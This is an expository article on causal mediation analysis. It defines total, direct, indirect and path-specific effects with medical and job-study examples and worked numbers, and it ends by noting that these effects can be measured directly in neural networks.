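# Direct and Total Effects in the Analysis of AI Models and Agent Incentives

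## Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of one variable on another is the whole difference the first makes to the second, through all routes. A direct effect excludes some of those routes, and an indirect effect is the effect through the excluded routes. The usual example is a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots inside a vessel. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. So the pill may raise a woman's risk directly, by its action on her body, and lower it indirectly, by preventing pregnancy.

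Hesslow published this case in 1976. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), whose definitions later writers build on, uses it to explain why a scientist might care about only one of the two routes. The total effect depends on how likely the women are to become pregnant, which varies with marital status and many other factors. The direct effect is a biological relationship that should be the same across societies. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in a paper also titled *Direct and Indirect Effects*, suppose that the two routes cancel exactly. A trial that measured only the total effect would then show no harm from the pill, although a woman who could not become pregnant anyway would face the full direct risk.

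The same distinction applies to research on AI systems. When an engineer switches off one component of a neural network and the output changes, the change may also reflect how the rest of the network reacted to the loss. Whether to count that reaction depends on what the engineer wants to know.

### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

The exact definitions rest on a structural causal model: a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and of random background factors. The smallest model with an indirect route has three variables. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, write it as three equations, which look like this with X for the cause and Y for the outcome:

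```
X = f(U1)
Z = g(X, U2)
Y = h(X, Z, U3)
```

In the pill example, X is whether a woman takes the pill, Z is whether she becomes pregnant, and Y is whether she develops a clot. U1, U2 and U3 cover all other differences between women, such as age and fertility. Z is a mediator, a variable on a causal path from a cause to an outcome.

An intervention on a variable replaces its equation in the model with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Y(x) is the value Y takes after an intervention that sets X to x. The background factors stay the same, so Y(1) and Y(0) describe the same woman with and without the pill. Women who chose the pill, however, may differ from women who did not in ways that bear on thrombosis. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Challenges in Statistics* that we may learn little about the causal effect from a simple comparison of such groups.

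Every effect is a comparison between two values of the cause. The baseline is called the reference value, written r below, and it is easy to forget because everyday speech leaves it out. Schamberg and colleagues distinguish the effect of winning the lottery on a person's spending from the effect of the lottery on spending in general. The first is large, while the second is close to zero because hardly anyone wins. The effects defined here are all of the first kind, in that they measure what happens when the cause changes from r to x, whether or not x is common.

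The remaining tool is the nested counterfactual Y(x, Z(r)), the value the outcome Y would take if the cause X were x and the mediator Z had the value it would have taken if X were r. To compute it, we first run the model with X set to r and record Z. We then run it again with the same background factors and X set to x, but replace Z with the recorded value. The resulting Y is Y(x, Z(r)). If the two values of X are the same, replacing Z changes nothing, so Y(x, Z(x)) equals Y(x).

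This procedure is hard to carry out on people. A researcher would have to find out how a patient behaves without a treatment, then treat the same patient while enforcing the old behaviour. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a crossover trial, in which each participant spends one period exposed and another unexposed, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions when researchers randomise only the exposure. The definitions are easier to apply to neural networks, because researchers can run a network twice on the same input and overwrite any of its internal values.

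### Five effects and what each is for

Pearl's second medical case shows why "direct" needs more than one definition. A drug gives some patients headaches, and those patients tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or may strengthen or weaken the drug. X is now the drug, Z the aspirin and Y recovery, and the reference value of X is no drug. The formulas below give the effect on one individual, and the effect on a population is the average of the individual effects.

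The total effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything downstream is free to respond:

TE = Y(x) − Y(r)

The total effect is the right number for a health service deciding whether to offer the drug to people whose aspirin habits it does not plan to change.

The controlled direct effect is the effect of the cause while the mediator stays at one stated value z:

CDE(z) = Y(x, z) − Y(r, z)

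A doctor deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during the treatment needs the controlled direct effect, computed once with aspirin and once without. This effect can differ for each value of z. Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation* explains that when the cause and mediator interact, there are as many controlled direct effects as the mediator has levels, and that without interaction all the direct effects are equal.

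The natural direct effect keeps the mediator, for each individual, at the value it takes under the reference value:

NDE = Y(x, Z(r)) − Y(r)

Pearl connects the natural direct effect to a decision by the drug's manufacturer. Suppose the firm can reformulate the drug so that it no longer causes headaches, and wants to know whether it will still work. With the new formula, each patient would take as much aspirin as they would without the drug, and the natural direct effect is the benefit the drug would still have. Setting everyone's aspirin to zero would not answer the firm's question, because people also take aspirin for headaches the drug doesn't cause. Pearl finds the same comparison in a court's test for discrimination in hiring.

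The controlled and natural direct effects can differ even for a single patient. For example, a patient might take aspirin if and only if she gets the drug, and the drug might work on her only when aspirin is present. Her natural direct effect is zero, because it holds her aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If she is prescribed aspirin whether or not she gets the drug, the drug cures her, so her controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. Both values are correct. The natural effect describes what the drug does through routes other than her aspirin use, given how she actually behaves, while the controlled effect describes what the drug would do if someone else fixed her aspirin intake.

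For the natural indirect effect the cause stays at its reference value and only the mediator changes:

NIE = Y(r, Z(x)) − Y(r)

In the aspirin case, withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken on it. Any change in recovery is then due to the extra aspirin. Pearl's business example makes the practical use plainer. A firm considers bluffing a competitor into believing that it has taken some decision which it has not in fact taken. The natural indirect effect of the decision, through the competitor's reaction, is what the bluff would be worth. (If the firm instead takes the decision and conceals it, the payoff is the natural direct effect.)

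The controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart, because holding variables constant can block the path through the mediator but not the direct arrow from X to Y. Changing the mediator from one fixed value to another while holding X constant does not measure an indirect effect either. Cinelli and colleagues point out that the resulting effect on Y can be large even when X has no influence on the mediator, in which case none of X's effect passes through it.

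The total indirect effect also changes only the mediator, but it does so while the cause is at its new value:

TIE = Y(x) − Y(x, Z(r))

Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate the total indirect effect with the Job Search Intervention Study, which invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops on job-search skills and sent 552 others a booklet of tips. The workshops were meant to relieve depression, partly by getting people back into work. The total indirect effect through employment is the improvement in mood that would be lost if everyone attended the workshops but each person's employment were what it would have been with the booklet. It is the quantity to use when a programme is already running and the question is how much one causal pathway contributes to its effect.

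The natural and total indirect effects differ whenever the mediator has a larger or smaller effect on the outcome when the cause is present than when it is absent. The total indirect effect minus the natural indirect effect is the mediated interaction, the part of the total effect that appears only when cause and mediator change together.

### One model, worked through

Let X and Z each be 0 or 1, and let the outcome be

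Y = 10 + 2X + 3Z + 4XZ

where Z equals 1 with probability 0.2 if X = 0 and with probability 0.7 if X = 1. The reference value is 0. When X is 0 the equation reduces to 10 + 3Z, and when X is 1 it becomes 12 + 7Z. Four averages are then enough for everything.

- With X at 0 and Z free, Y averages 10 + 3 × 0.2 = 10.6.
- With X at 1 and Z free, it averages 12 + 7 × 0.7 = 16.9.
- With X at 1 and Z as it would be under X = 0, it averages 12 + 7 × 0.2 = 13.4.
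- With X at 0 and Z as it would be under X = 1, it averages 10 + 3 × 0.7 = 12.1.

| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 16.9 − 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Controlled direct effect, Z at 0 | 12 − 10 | 2 |
| Controlled direct effect, Z at 1 | 19 − 13 | 6 |
| Natural direct effect | 13.4 − 10.6 | 2.8 |
| Natural indirect effect | 12.1 − 10.6 | 1.5 |
| Total indirect effect | 16.9 − 13.4 | 3.5 |
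| Mediated interaction | 3.5 − 1.5 | 2.0 |

The natural direct and indirect effects sum to 4.3, which is 2.0 less than the total effect. The difference is the mediated interaction, which equals the product term's coefficient, 4, multiplied by 0.5, the amount by which X raises the probability that Z is 1.

The simplest assumption that fits these probabilities is that setting X = 1 never changes Z from 1 to 0 for anyone. Under that assumption, 20 per cent of the population have Z = 1 whatever the value of X, 50 per cent have Z = 1 only if X = 1, and 30 per cent never have Z = 1.

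| Share of population | Z without X, with X | Y without X, with X | Total | Natural direct | Natural indirect | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1, 1 | 13, 19 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0, 1 | 10, 19 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 30% | 0, 0 | 10, 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Weight the rows by their shares and the averages come back: 6.3, 2.8, 1.5 and 2.0. All of the mediation happens in the middle group. The first group has a natural direct effect of 6 rather than 2, because its members have the mediator already and the cause works better in its presence. That boost counts as direct, since X did nothing to bring Z about. (A different arrangement of who responds to X would change the rows but not the averages, because Y depends on nothing except X and Z.)

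The question of what fraction of the effect goes through Z has several answers in this model, even though every number in the model is known exactly. The natural indirect effect is 24 per cent of the total effect, and the total indirect effect is 56 per cent. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total leaves 68 per cent if Z is held at 0 and 5 per cent if Z is held at 1. These last two figures, which are not indirect effects, show how much of the total effect would disappear if somebody fixed Z for everyone, and that amount includes the boost to people whose Z was 1 from the start.

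The example also shows that what Pearl wrote about the pill holds only under certain conditions. Pearl shows that in a simple model like this one, the natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each value of the mediator is when X is at its reference value. Here that average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. In a population where Z is 1 half the time without X, the same equation for Y gives a natural direct effect of 4, while the controlled direct effects stay at 2 and 6. So a direct effect found in one society applies in another without adjustment if it is a controlled direct effect, or if the cause and mediator do not interact. If the pill's danger differed between pregnant and non-pregnant women, its natural direct effect would vary with the pregnancy rate, just as the total effect does.

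### Why the parts need not add up

In the deterministic model Z = X and Y = XZ, changing X from its reference value of 0 to 1 changes both Z and Y from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. The natural direct effect is 0, because setting X to 1 while holding Z at 0 gives Y = 1 × 0 = 0. The natural indirect effect is also 0, because holding X at 0 while setting Z to 1 gives Y = 0 × 1 = 0. The total effect is therefore entirely mediated interaction.

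These two equations describe the case of Pearl's aspirin patient. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a similar case from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then works with them to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the natural direct and natural indirect effects are both zero. Anyone who checked only those two effects would conclude that the drug did nothing.

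Reversing the comparison in the same model, so that 1 is the reference value and 0 is the new one, gives a total effect of −1. Setting X to 0 while Z stays at 1 takes Y from 1 to 0, so the natural direct effect is −1. Setting Z to 0 while X stays at 1 also takes Y to 0, so the natural indirect effect is −1. The direct and indirect effects now sum to −2, twice the total effect. The mechanism is the same in both directions, and Y is 1 only when X and Z are both 1. Changing just one of them from 0 to 1 therefore leaves Y at 0 when the other stays at 0, while changing either one from 1 to 0 is enough to take Y to 0.

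Pearl's Theorem 3 states the rule that does hold in general, and it uses both directions:

TE(r to x) = NIE(r to x) − NDE(x to r)

TE(r to x) = NDE(r to x) − NIE(x to r)

The first line follows from adding and subtracting Y(r, Z(x)) in Y(x) − Y(r), which splits the difference into two parts. The first part, Y(r, Z(x)) − Y(r), is the natural indirect effect of going from r to x. The second, Y(x) − Y(r, Z(x)), is the direct effect of going from x back to r with its sign reversed, since that effect moves the cause back to r and leaves the mediator at Z(x). The second line follows in the same way from adding and subtracting Y(x, Z(r)). In the worked example, the direct effect of going from x back to r is 12.1 − 16.9 = −4.8, and subtracting it from the natural indirect effect of 1.5 gives the total effect of 6.3. The indirect effect of going from x back to r is 13.4 − 16.9 = −3.5, which is the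 total indirect effect with its sign reversed.

In a linear model the return journey is the outward one with the sign changed, because each effect is proportional to the change in the cause. Replace −NDE(x to r) by NDE(r to x) in the theorem and the familiar sum appears: total equals direct plus indirect. A little algebra shows where the sum breaks. Let the average of Z be p + qX, and let Y = a + bX + cZ + dXZ. For a change in X from 0 to 1,

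- the natural direct effect is b + dp,
- the natural indirect effect is cq,
- the mediated interaction is dq.

If d is zero, the mediated interaction is zero, the natural direct effect and every controlled direct effect equal the coefficient b, and the indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along the path from X to Z to Y. A researcher who works only with such models therefore doesn't need to distinguish between the direct effects. Neural networks are not linear in this way, and biological systems usually aren't either.

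*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) argues that mediated interaction often corresponds to a mechanism doctors already recognise, even though it can look like a mere remainder after the other effects are calculated. For example, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflamed tissue can become cancerous. In the paper's simplified account, the inflammation subsides before it does harm if the reflux stops. Reflux must therefore both cause the inflammation and still be present while the inflammation turns into cancer. This gives Y = XZ with Z = X, where X is reflux, Z is inflammation and Y is cancer. By contrast, heavy radiation that destroys the gonads causes infertility whether or not the radiation continues, so the natural indirect effect accounts for the entire effect.

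Their oddest example is the clownfish. Every clownfish starts life male, and in each group one adult turns female. The female comes from the group of males and then needs a male to have offspring. Neither males alone nor a female alone can produce any, so the whole effect of the males on the number of offspring is mediated interaction. They concede that real diseases will mix the cases, but it is still useful to ask, as they do, whether the mediator in a mechanism still needs the cause once it has changed.

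Mediated interaction can also be negative. Suppose again that Z = X, but that Y is 1 when either X or Z is 1. From reference value 0, changing either X or Z alone makes Y 1, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both 1. The total effect is also 1, so the mediated interaction is −1. The total indirect effect is 0 because the mediator Z makes no difference when X is 1. In redundant systems like this one, an investigator who computed only the total indirect effect would wrongly conclude that the mediator is irrelevant.

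### Direct relative to what?

Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the model includes. Pearl describes the direct effect as an influence "not mediated by other variables in the model". Something always stands between cause and outcome, but it makes the effect indirect only if the model includes it. If the pill promotes clotting by changing the composition of the blood, this effect on thrombosis is direct in a model whose only mediator is pregnancy and indirect in a model that also includes blood composition.

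Cinelli and colleagues give an example from a study of families. A younger brother may affect a first child's education by absorbing resources that the parents would otherwise have spent on the elder child. He may also affect it because parents who wanted a boy then have fewer children overall. Cinelli and colleagues call the first effect direct and the second indirect, though money spent on the brother is an intermediate step just as family size is. The first effect counts as direct because the model includes family size as a mediator but leaves out the family budget.

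The job-search study has the same structure, with more of the steps written out. The workshops may raise people's confidence in their own abilities, confidence may help them find work, and both may lift their mood. If employment is the only chosen mediator, the path from workshop to confidence to mood is part of the direct effect, but it becomes part of the indirect effect if confidence is added as a mediator. Steen and Vansteelandt therefore define the direct effect as everything that does not go through the chosen mediator, which can include paths through other variables.

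Suppose that, in the worked example, the path from X to Y that bypasses Z runs through another variable W, which always equals X, so that the equation is really Y = 10 + 2W + 3Z + 4WZ. With Z as the only mediator, the natural direct effect is still 2.8. If W and Z are both treated as mediators, it is 0 and the natural indirect effect is 6.3. The total effect is 6.3 either way, because its definition does not involve mediators. A claim that one thing directly affects another is therefore incomplete without a list of the variables that the effect bypasses, and a finding of no direct effect may mean only that the investigator measured many of the intermediate steps.

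Pearl notes that one could represent the drug firm's plan to remove the side effect by adding a variable for "the effect of treatment on headache" and setting it to zero, but that the natural direct effect gives the same answer without this awkward variable. The idea behind the natural direct effect extends to path-specific effects, which are transmitted along a chosen set of causal paths while the other paths keep their reference behaviour.

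### The clash of names

The four natural-type contrasts have more names than necessary. Robins and Greenland named them first, in 1992, using "pure" and "total". A pure direct or indirect effect excludes the interaction, while a total direct or indirect effect includes it. The overall total effect is exactly the sum of the pure direct and total indirect effects, and also of the total direct and pure indirect effects.

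Pearl replaced "pure" with "natural" and defined both natural effects from the reference value. Pearl's natural indirect effect is therefore the pure indirect effect, and it does not in general sum with the natural direct effect to the total. Many later writers wanted a pair that did. In the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Peng Ding calls the total indirect effect the "natural indirect effect", and mentions that one could also define it with the treatment at 0 but that the decomposition would then fail. Steen and Vansteelandt do the same and say they adopt Pearl's terminology, although Pearl's own formula has the cause at its reference value. Cinelli and colleagues keep Pearl's indirect effect and change the direct effect to make the sum hold. Their "natural direct effect" has the mediator at its new value, which makes it the total direct effect of 1992.

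| Contrast | Robins and Greenland | Pearl | Steen and Vansteelandt; Ding's textbook | Cinelli and colleagues | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(x, Z(r)) − Y(r) | pure direct | natural direct | natural direct | — | 2.8 |
| Y(x) − Y(r, Z(x)) | total direct | — | — | natural direct | 4.8 |
| Y(r, Z(x)) − Y(r) | pure indirect | natural indirect | — | natural indirect | 1.5 |
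| Y(x) − Y(x, Z(r)) | total indirect | — | natural indirect | — | 3.5 |

In 2013 Tyler VanderWeele kept the terms "pure" and "total" but removed the need to choose between the two pairs. He split the total effect into the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction, which now had its own name. In the worked example, the total effect is 2.8 + 1.5 + 2.0. A reader can calculate any of the other effects from these three numbers.

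Two researchers can even correctly compute a "natural indirect effect" in the same model and get opposite signs, because they define it differently. In an exercise in Ding's textbook, the cause X raises the mediator Z by 1, and the outcome contains the terms cZ + dXZ, with c = 1, d = −1.5 and half the population exposed. The mediator then raises the outcome by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 on average, so both links look positive. But the textbook's natural indirect effect is (1 − 1.5) × 1 = −0.5, while Pearl's is +1.

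The total indirect effect has the advantage that it and the natural direct effect add up to the total effect. Steen and Vansteelandt observe that the same split works for ratios, which multiply instead of adding. In the worked example, 16.9 ÷ 10.6, about 1.59, is the product of 13.4 ÷ 10.6 and 16.9 ÷ 13.4, each about 1.26. Pearl's version has the advantage that both natural effects start from the same baseline, so each describes what a single change would do to the world as it stands. From here on, "natural indirect effect" has Pearl's sense, and the version with the cause at its new value is called the total indirect effect. In other texts, it is safer to check the formula to see which value the cause is held at while the mediator changes.

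## Effects along chosen paths, and when they can be measured

Natural direct and indirect effects divide causal paths into those that avoid the mediator and those that run through it, but some questions concern a different set of paths. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. The drug, the pneumonia and both remedies affect survival directly, while the headaches affect it only through the painkillers. A doctor who suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it, while all its other consequences, including the pneumonia, followed as usual. Neither the natural direct effect nor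 the natural indirect effect measures this, because the doctor wants to block one path through the side effects and leave the others open.

### Pearl's construction

In a causal graph, each variable is a function of its direct causes, and each arrow into it stands for one input to that function. Pearl defines a path-specific effect by freezing some of these inputs instead of holding whole variables constant. The procedure has four steps.

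1. Choose the arrows that make up the paths of interest.
2. Run the model with the cause at its reference value r, and record every variable.
3. Rewrite each function so that any input along an unchosen arrow is a constant, equal to its recorded value. Leave the inputs along chosen arrows free.
4. Change the cause from r to x in the altered model. The change in the outcome is the path-specific effect.

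Choosing only the arrow from X to Y gives the natural direct effect, and choosing every arrow except that one gives the natural indirect effect.

Pearl's illustration has four variables. X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. That makes three paths from X to Y:

```
X → Z → Y
X → W → Y
X → Z → W → Y
```

To find the effect along the longest path, we can't hold Z or W constant, since both have to change for the path to carry anything. Instead, W receives the new value of Z but the reference value of X, and Y receives the new value of W but the recorded value of Z, written z* here. Leaving out the background factors, the altered model is

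```
Z = fZ(x)
W = fW(Z, r)
Y = fY(z*, W)
```

For example, let Z = 1 + X, W = Z(1 + X) and Y = ZW. At the reference value X = 0, Z, W and Y all equal 1. When X changes to 1 and every variable responds, Z is 2, W is 4 and Y is 8, so the total effect is 7. Along the longest path alone, Z becomes 2, W becomes 2 × 1 = 2 and Y becomes 1 × 2 = 2, an effect of 1. Each of the other two paths alone also has an effect of 1. The three effects add up to 3, and the remaining 4 appears only when several paths are active together, for the same reason that mediated interaction exists.

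### Why experiments may not be enough

All these quantities combine behaviour under two settings of the cause, but a person can experience only one setting at a time. Suppose half of the untreated patients in one trial take aspirin. In another trial, half of the patients assigned both the drug and aspirin recover, and nobody recovers without both. The natural direct effect of the drug is then the share of patients who would recover if everyone received the drug but took aspirin only if they would have taken it untreated.

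These results are compatible with very different answers. If the patients who take aspirin anyway are exactly those whom the combination cures, the effect is 50 per cent. If they are exactly the patients whom it doesn't cure, the effect is zero. If aspirin habits have nothing to do with who benefits, it is 25 per cent. Larger trials would not help, because once a patient has taken the drug, nobody can observe what he or she would have done without it. (Records of earlier habits help only if the habits would have stayed the same.)

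Researchers usually get past this by assuming cross-world independence. Among people with the same measured background characteristics, the outcome Y(x, z) must be statistically independent of Z(r), the value the mediator would have taken under the reference setting. If there is also no unmeasured confounding, the average of the nested counterfactual becomes a weighted sum:

average of Y(x, Z(r)) = Σ over z of [average of Y(x, z)] × [probability that Z(r) = z]

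With the aspirin figures this gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent.

Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, list four requirements for the calculation. The measured characteristics must account for all confounding between exposure and outcome, between mediator and outcome, and between exposure and mediator, and cross-world independence must hold. Randomising both the exposure and the mediator satisfies the three requirements about confounding. No experiment can guarantee cross-world independence, and Cinelli and colleagues add that none can falsify it either. In the previous section's three-equation model, cross-world independence follows if the background factors U2 and U3 are independent, but that is itself an assumption that trials on people cannot fully check.

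### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects remain out of reach even if the background factors are independent. Pearl pointed out that the effect along X → Z → W → Y is one of them, and left open the question of which effects experiments can determine. Avin and colleagues answered it four years later. Experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if the graph contains a variable R, other than the cause, that meets three conditions:

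- a chosen path leads from the cause to R,
- a chosen path leads from R to the outcome,
- an unchosen path also leads from R to the outcome.

In Pearl's graph, Z meets all three conditions, because W has to receive Z's new value while Y receives Z's old one. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because it "tries to have it both ways", like a witness who changes their story.

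The smallest graph with this problem is Pearl's without the arrow from X to W. Avin and colleagues prove the point by constructing two models that give the same results in every possible experiment but different values for the effect. In both models, W copies Z, and Y is 1 if Z is 1, if W is 1, or if a fair coin lands heads. The models differ only in how Z responds to X.

| Share of population | First model: Z when X = 0, X = 1 | Second model: Z when X = 0, X = 1 |
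|---|---|---|
| One third | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| One third | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| One third | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both models Z is 1 for two thirds of people when X is 0 and for one third when X is 1, so a trial gives the same results for both. The average of Y is 5/6 at X = 0 and 2/3 at X = 1, a total effect of −1/6. The effect along the path through W differs between the models. For this effect, Y depends directly on the value Z has at X = 0, and through W on the value Z has at X = 1. In the first model at least one of these values is 1 for everybody, so Y is always 1 and the effect is 1/6. In the second model both values are 0 for a third of people, whose Y depends on the coin, so the average stays at 5/6 and the effect is zero.

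The doctor's question about AZT and antibiotics can't be answered for the same reason. Pneumonia is the recanting witness, because it would need to take its value with AZT when affecting survival and its value without AZT when affecting antibiotic use. The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so need only one value.

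Experiments determine the effect when there is no recanting witness and no two variables share an unmeasured cause. Avin and colleagues show that every such effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause itself. Steen and Vansteelandt state this as the rule that each arrow out of the treatment may carry only one treatment value. In linear models, even an effect with a recanting witness can be determined.

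The condition also matters for ordinary mediation analysis. In the job-search study, confidence is a recanting witness for the indirect effect through employment if the workshops raise it and it affects both employment and mood. Measuring confidence doesn't help. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* makes this point about any earlier mediator that confounds a later one, and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) therefore uses effects with a different definition, discussed below.

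Some of these effects can still be measured. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a graph of this shape and switches its four paths, one after another, from the new treatment value to the old one. In the job-search case, the difficulty affects two paths: workshop to confidence to mood, and workshop to confidence to employment to mood. Their combined effect in this sequence needs no contradictory values, but splitting it between them does. The path from workshop to employment to mood, which bypasses confidence, also avoids the contradiction. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies a path of this kind, though it still needs a cross-world assumption. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops four strategies that use proxy variables when there is unmeasured confounding.

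### The objection that nobody can test them

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be one that observation could refute. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that a strict follower of Popper would therefore regard mediation analysis as metaphysics, because no experiment on people reveals Y(x, Z(r)) when x and r differ. In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid went further and objected even to writing Y(1) and Y(0) side by side, since nobody observes both for the same person. The textbook replies that experiments can refute claims about the distribution of Y(1) or of Y(0) separately, but not claims about Y(x, Z(r)) when x and r differ.

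Dawid later helped to develop an alternative. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, define a direct effect as a comparison of two interventions. The experimenter sets X to a different value in each, then draws Z at random from the same distribution in both. If that distribution puts all its weight on one value, the result is the controlled direct effect. If Z is drawn from the distribution it has when X is at its reference value, the result corresponds to the natural direct effect. In the previous section's worked example, the experimenter would set X to 1 for everyone and give a random 20 per cent of people Z = 1. The average outcome would be 13.4, as before, but calculating it would not require any claim about which people would have had Z = 1 otherwise.

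A placebo trial comes close to doing this in practice. Everyone receives a tablet, so both groups experience the same psychological effect of being treated, and the difference in their outcomes is the drug's direct chemical effect. A noticeable side effect undermines this comparison because patients can then guess what they took. Didelez and colleagues treat the natural direct effect as undefined in that case, since it is unclear whether the side effect should take its treated or untreated value. They also concede that real manipulations rarely match the idea behind natural effects, and conclude that effects with some other chosen distribution of Z are often more relevant.

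Random draws can mislead when the aim is to find a mechanism. Suppose the workshops get half of the participants a job that does nothing for their mood. The other half stay unemployed either way, though a job would have lifted their mood by one point. The workshops improve nobody's mood through employment, so the natural indirect effect is zero. But if jobs are assigned at random, raising everyone's chance of having one from 0 to 50 per cent, half of the second group find work and the average mood rises by 0.25. This calculation correctly predicts what a lottery for jobs would do, but it doesn't show that the workshops work through employment. Interventional direct and indirect effects also sum to an analogue of the total effect, which may differ from the total effect itself.

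Robins and Richardson proposed a different solution in 2010. As *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) explains, they suppose that a treatment has two components, one that affects the outcome only through the mediator and one that affects it only by other routes. Everyone in the existing data received both components or neither, but a future trial could assign them separately. In Pearl's drug example, if one ingredient causes the headaches and another acts on the disease, the firm's reformulated drug contains only the second. A trial of the new formula measures what would happen without the headaches, so there is no need to imagine the same patient in two worlds.

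Effects defined in this way are called separable effects. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser developed the idea in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), where they prove that separable effects remain closely tied to nested counterfactuals unless there is a recanting witness. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) mentions the further advantage that separable effects are well defined even when the outcome is survival and the mediator changes over time, a case where natural effects are not. The same paper warns that if the treatment affects a confounder of mediator and outcome, separable effects no longer reflect only mediation through that mediator. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) says that the proposed ways of splitting the treatment in such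 cases change the original question.

The objection is therefore valid for a natural effect when no one can propose a suitable intervention. Both alternatives replace that effect with one that a trial could measure, but each gives the natural effect's value only under its own assumptions.

### How data analysis mixes up the effects

Many errors arise before an analyst gets to nested counterfactuals. Consider the linear model Y = 10 + 2X + 3Z, in which changing X from 0 to 1 raises the average of Z by 0.5. The total effect of X is 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. A regression of Y on X and Z gives X a coefficient of 2, which is its direct effect. An analyst who reports 2 as the total effect leaves out the 1.5 that runs through the mediator, Z. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, call this overadjustment bias, and they also use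 the term for controlling for a variable that merely reflects the mediator.

The same regression gives Z a coefficient of 3, which is its total effect because nothing lies between Z and Y. One column of results therefore contains both a direct effect and a total effect without distinguishing them. Medical papers often put such a column in their second table, and *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named the mistake of reading all the entries as the same kind of effect. A researcher studying Z would be right to include X, which confounds the relation between Z and Y, but wrong to report the coefficient of X as its total effect. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model applies the same adjustments to every variable, although each variable may need different ones. An analyst who wants several total effects may therefore have to fit several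 regressions.

Estimates of the direct effect can be wrong if the mediator and the outcome share a cause, even when X is randomised. The best-known example is smoking in pregnancy, which raises the risks of low birth weight and infant death. Among US infants born in 1991, smokers' infants had higher mortality overall, but among infants with low birth weight, their mortality was 0.79 times that of non-smokers' infants. Jacob Yerushalmy had already reported this pattern and, according to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, also found that it reversed above about 3,000 grams. *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* reports that such results raised doubts about whether maternal smoking was harmful.

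*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* gives VanderWeele's explanation. A smoker's baby may be small because of the smoking, but a non-smoker's baby must be small for some other reason, possibly malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be much more dangerous. To see how large the distortion can be, suppose that smokers and non-smokers each have 10,000 births, including 200 babies with a serious defect that makes them small.

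| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Small babies with the defect | 200, of whom 40 die (20%) | 200, of whom 44 die (22%) |
| Other small babies | 200, of whom 4 die (2%) | 1,000, of whom 30 die (3%) |
| All small babies | 400, of whom 44 die (11%) | 1,200, of whom 74 die (6.2%) |

Smoking raises mortality in both kinds of small baby, yet small babies as a whole seem more likely to survive if their mothers smoke. A controlled direct effect requires holding birth weight fixed by intervention, which is different from comparing babies who happen to be small. The same puzzle occurs with preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* describes estimates in which preeclampsia's direct effect on infant mortality looks protective, while its effect through premature birth looks harmful.

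When a shared cause may be missing from the data, researchers can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain away an estimated effect. Ding and VanderWeele do this for a study of gene variants that raise the risk of lung cancer, with smoking as the mediator. The estimated direct effect multiplied the risk by 1.72, while the indirect effect multiplied it by only 1.03. To explain away the direct effect, a hidden factor would have to be associated with cancer and also with the variants, where the second association arises from comparing people who smoke equally. Both associations would have to exceed a ratio of 1.72, and the larger would have to exceed 2.83. Biologists would have to judge whether a factor that strong exists.

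### When every function can be run again

These effects are hard to measure in people, but an engineer can measure them in a neural network or a simulator by running the same case twice. In the second run, with the same random seed, the engineer feeds values stored from the first run along some connections and new values along others, as Pearl's construction requires. Cross-world independence is then unnecessary, because both values are available for the same case. The skip connections of many networks create recanting witnesses everywhere, but these don't prevent measurement, because the engineer can send one value of such a variable to one component and another value to the next. If the two models of Avin and colleagues were available as programs, anyone could tell them apart by running each simulated person twice.

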